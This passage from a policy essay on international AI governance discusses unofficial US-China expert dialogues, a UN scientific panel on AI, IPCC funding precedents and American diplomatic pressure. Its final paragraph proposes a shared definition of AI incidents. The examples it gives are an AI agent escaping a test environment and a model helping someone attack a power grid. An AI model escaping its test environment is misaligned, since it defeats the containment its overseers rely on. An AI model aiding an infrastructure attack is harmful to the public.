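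Experts can also take part without their governments. The United States nominated no authors for the IPCC's current round of reports, but Carbon Brief counted 55 authors working at American institutions, nominated by other organisations. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel, which the government would normally have paid for. Government employees find this harder. In 2025 NASA ended its contract to support one of the IPCC's working groups and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by the group's co-chair. AI experts at national testing institutes, who may know the most about unreleased models, could lose their support or jobs in the same way.

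Unofficial meetings need even less political support. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have long held a dialogue whose participants can discuss new issues before their governments have settled positions. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) presents such talks as a place to test ideas and find possible common ground. American and Chinese experts also agreed on a list of research priorities in the Singapore Consensus.

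People at these meetings can speak more freely because they cannot commit anyone, but for the same reason a government can ignore whatever they agree. There is no public evidence that unofficial talks led to the September agreement between Trump and Xi. Unofficial talks are a good way to prepare for a joint assessment and to keep scientists in contact when official relations are bad, but they cannot replace a body that reports to governments.

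### What a body can do without Washington's support

The UN Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, all serving in a personal capacity. The Americans took their seats even though their government voted against the entire list of members, which shows that American scientists can serve without their government's support. The Chinese members have their government's support, so their presence does not show whether Chinese scientists could work for a body that Beijing opposed.

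With these members, the Panel finished its July report on time, and in September it published a critical account of an American company's conduct. Despite American opposition, the Panel still had American expertise and the evidence that OpenAI, METR and others had made public. But the four members' participation does not mean that either government accepts the findings, and the Panel has no right to see either government's classified tests.

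Even if the American and Chinese governments reject the Panel's findings, other countries can use them to decide which AI systems to buy or allow. According to the Panel's July report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. A large market such as the European Union can also require tests of any company that wants to sell there. American and Chinese developers would then have to respond to evidence that their governments had rejected.

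A government outside the body can also obstruct it. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries and individual negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the plan was delayed. AI gives the United States another source of pressure. Experts at the Brookings discussion said that many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Countries worried about losing access might hesitate to endorse a finding that the White House disliked.

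A Commission could more easily survive a loss of funding. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or roughly $67 million. When it cut its payments in 2017, other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed its payments. The UN Panel already operates on money from other governments and a private donor. A Commission could protect itself by never depending on one large contributor.

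The American position could also change. The terms of the UN Panel's current members end three weeks after the next American president takes office, so a new administration could soon support their successors. The United States could easily return to the IPCC, because the IPCC's loose membership means it would not have to rejoin formally. A Commission could likewise keep a place open for any state that wanted to return, without requiring a new treaty or vote.

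In the meantime, experts could help the United States and China without asking either government to endorse an international body. The two countries have a channel for reporting AI incidents but no public definition of an incident. A Commission could propose one, with examples such as an AI agent that escapes a test environment or a model that helps someone attack a power grid. American and Chinese officials could then adopt the definition in their talks and present it as their own.
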